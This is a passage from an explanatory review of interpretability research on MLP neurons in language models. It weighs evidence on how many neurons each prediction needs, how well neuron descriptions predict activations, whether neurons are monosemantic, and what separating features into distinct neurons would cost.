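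The number measures how much there is to explain in a single prediction. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token, compared with 8 in the Sparse Transformer. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read the 286,000 descriptions needed across all layers for each token. A larger model can therefore have more selective neurons and still be harder to explain completely.

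These counts may be too high, because the test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, and a neuron's effect also depends on the size of the vector it writes. A better selection might need fewer neurons. The 200 neurons in the grammar circuit don't contradict the counts, because that circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural, while the frozen neurons supply the average of everything else. The test by inneratom-ai removes neurons completely and measures the whole prediction.

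The figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depend on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it runs on every token. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the limit.

Part of the selectivity in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router, which sends only certain tokens to each expert. In two other models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those groups. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the model is reading.

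### Can descriptions predict what neurons do?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a language model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95 per cent accurate when the comparison passages were random text. Second, it simulated each neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was removed, putting the simulated values in its place repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Third, an AI used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

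The simulation result is the strongest of the three, because its test requires a description to predict how strongly a neuron fires and checks the effect on the model. Random text makes the first test easier, since a description such as "ships" would easily separate passages about the *Titanic* from random passages even if the neuron responded only to the *Titanic*. The tests are also more informative about strong activations than weak ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken.

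*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, argues that descriptions also need to work on unfamiliar text, since a major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web pages could fail on all of these.

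Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), two Anthropic researchers selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

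### Does each neuron carry one feature?

A neuron can have an accurate description that lists several features, so good predictions don't show that it is monosemantic. Cammarata's main evidence on this point is an estimate for Qwen3-32B. The estimate treats the two signs of a neuron's activation separately, because many recent models use neurons of the form

activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

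The weight vectors w_gate and w_up each produce a weighted sum of the input x. SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The SiLU factor therefore acts as a gate, while the w_up factor can make the result strongly positive or strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the direction of the neuron's output vector, so each sign, which Cammarata calls a pole, can serve a different function.

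Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The share of whole neurons with one main job per sign would be lower, about 81 per cent if the two poles were independent.

Cammarata treats the 90 per cent estimate as a rough guide. It depends on how many weak activations the count includes and on what qualifies as one thing. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much more interpretable neurons themselves have become. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

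The estimate also relies on what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The theory of superposition predicts instead that neurons will combine features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Finding mostly related features in each neuron is therefore evidence against arbitrary packing.

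But a neuron that fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself" still represents two properties of the input, and its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. A chain of small steps can also connect almost any two concepts. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron whose range extends from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, which is better evidence than finding a connection afterwards. A stricter test would be to mix the inputs of two unrelated neurons and check whether people who didn't know about the mixing found an equally convincing chain.

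Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by studying a neuron's role in the network. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for almost all of their causal effect. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

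In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look mainly at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs cover two unrelated subjects, but its output has a single effect, making "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

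They used the Jacobian lens to read a neuron's output. The lens estimates how a change in a model's internal state would affect the words it produces. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise at some token positions can corrupt this estimate. If the lens misses a neuron's second concept, the 1 per cent figure will be too low.

Other work still finds several features in one neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, often unrelated, so a single description of such a neuron is too vague. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, which uses only a model's weights. A neuron with one clear concept should relate strongly to a few words and weakly to the rest of the vocabulary. ROTATE rotates each neuron's weights to find directions with this property, and it found them in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B.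 If every neuron already lined up with a single concept, the rotation would be unnecessary.

Features can also belong to groups of neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) describes features made of neurons that are active together. These features steered models better than SAE latents did, and the same combinations of neurons appeared in several related features. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

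There is therefore good evidence that a few neurons can control a particular behaviour, and fairly good evidence that short descriptions predict strong activations. The evidence that each neuron carries one feature is much weaker, because the answer depends on whether researchers judge a neuron by its inputs, its output or its role in a circuit. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a model can also represent things through combinations of units, without a separate feature for each thing.

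### Is there an inherent cost?

If neurons are already separate, a design that separates them should lose almost no capability. None of these language-model studies tests this by training a separated model alongside an ordinary one, so none gives a compute multiplier. The closest comparison is the Sparse Transformer. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, so the ordinary neurons in that experiment were far from as clear as they could be. But the models were tiny, and GPT-4o-mini wrote its descriptions only from passages that activated each neuron. The agents in the Goodfire study could run experiments, so they might have found clear meanings for more of the ordinary neurons.

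There is a theoretical case that separating features in MLPs would lose little capability. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than superposition saved. Hänni and colleagues had shown that such correction is possible, but not that training would lead to it. Linsefors also notes that VPD, a method for splitting a model into subcomponents, produced fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If this view is right, separating features would lose much more capability in the residual stream, where dimensions are scarce, than in the MLPs.

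*MonoQPM* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which explicitly splitting neurons improved the models' predictions. Most of the resulting neurons were still uninterpretable, however, so the gains don't show that features can be made readable without hurting performance.

The effect of separating features also depends on how finely a designer separates them. Suppose a model has 100 neurons with clear but broad meanings and represents each fact with a different combination of three. It can distinguish up to 161,700 facts this way. A researcher could reasonably call every neuron readable, but giving each fact its own neuron would require 161,700 neurons. Ordinary models could therefore have clear neurons, as Cammarata argues, and still become much larger or less capable if designers made them separate features further.

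Even if the neurons in ordinary models are clear, researchers would still have a reason to use weight-sparse models, because these have far fewer connections to explain. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce most of a simple grammatical choice in an ordinary model, and better descriptions of its neurons would not reduce that number.
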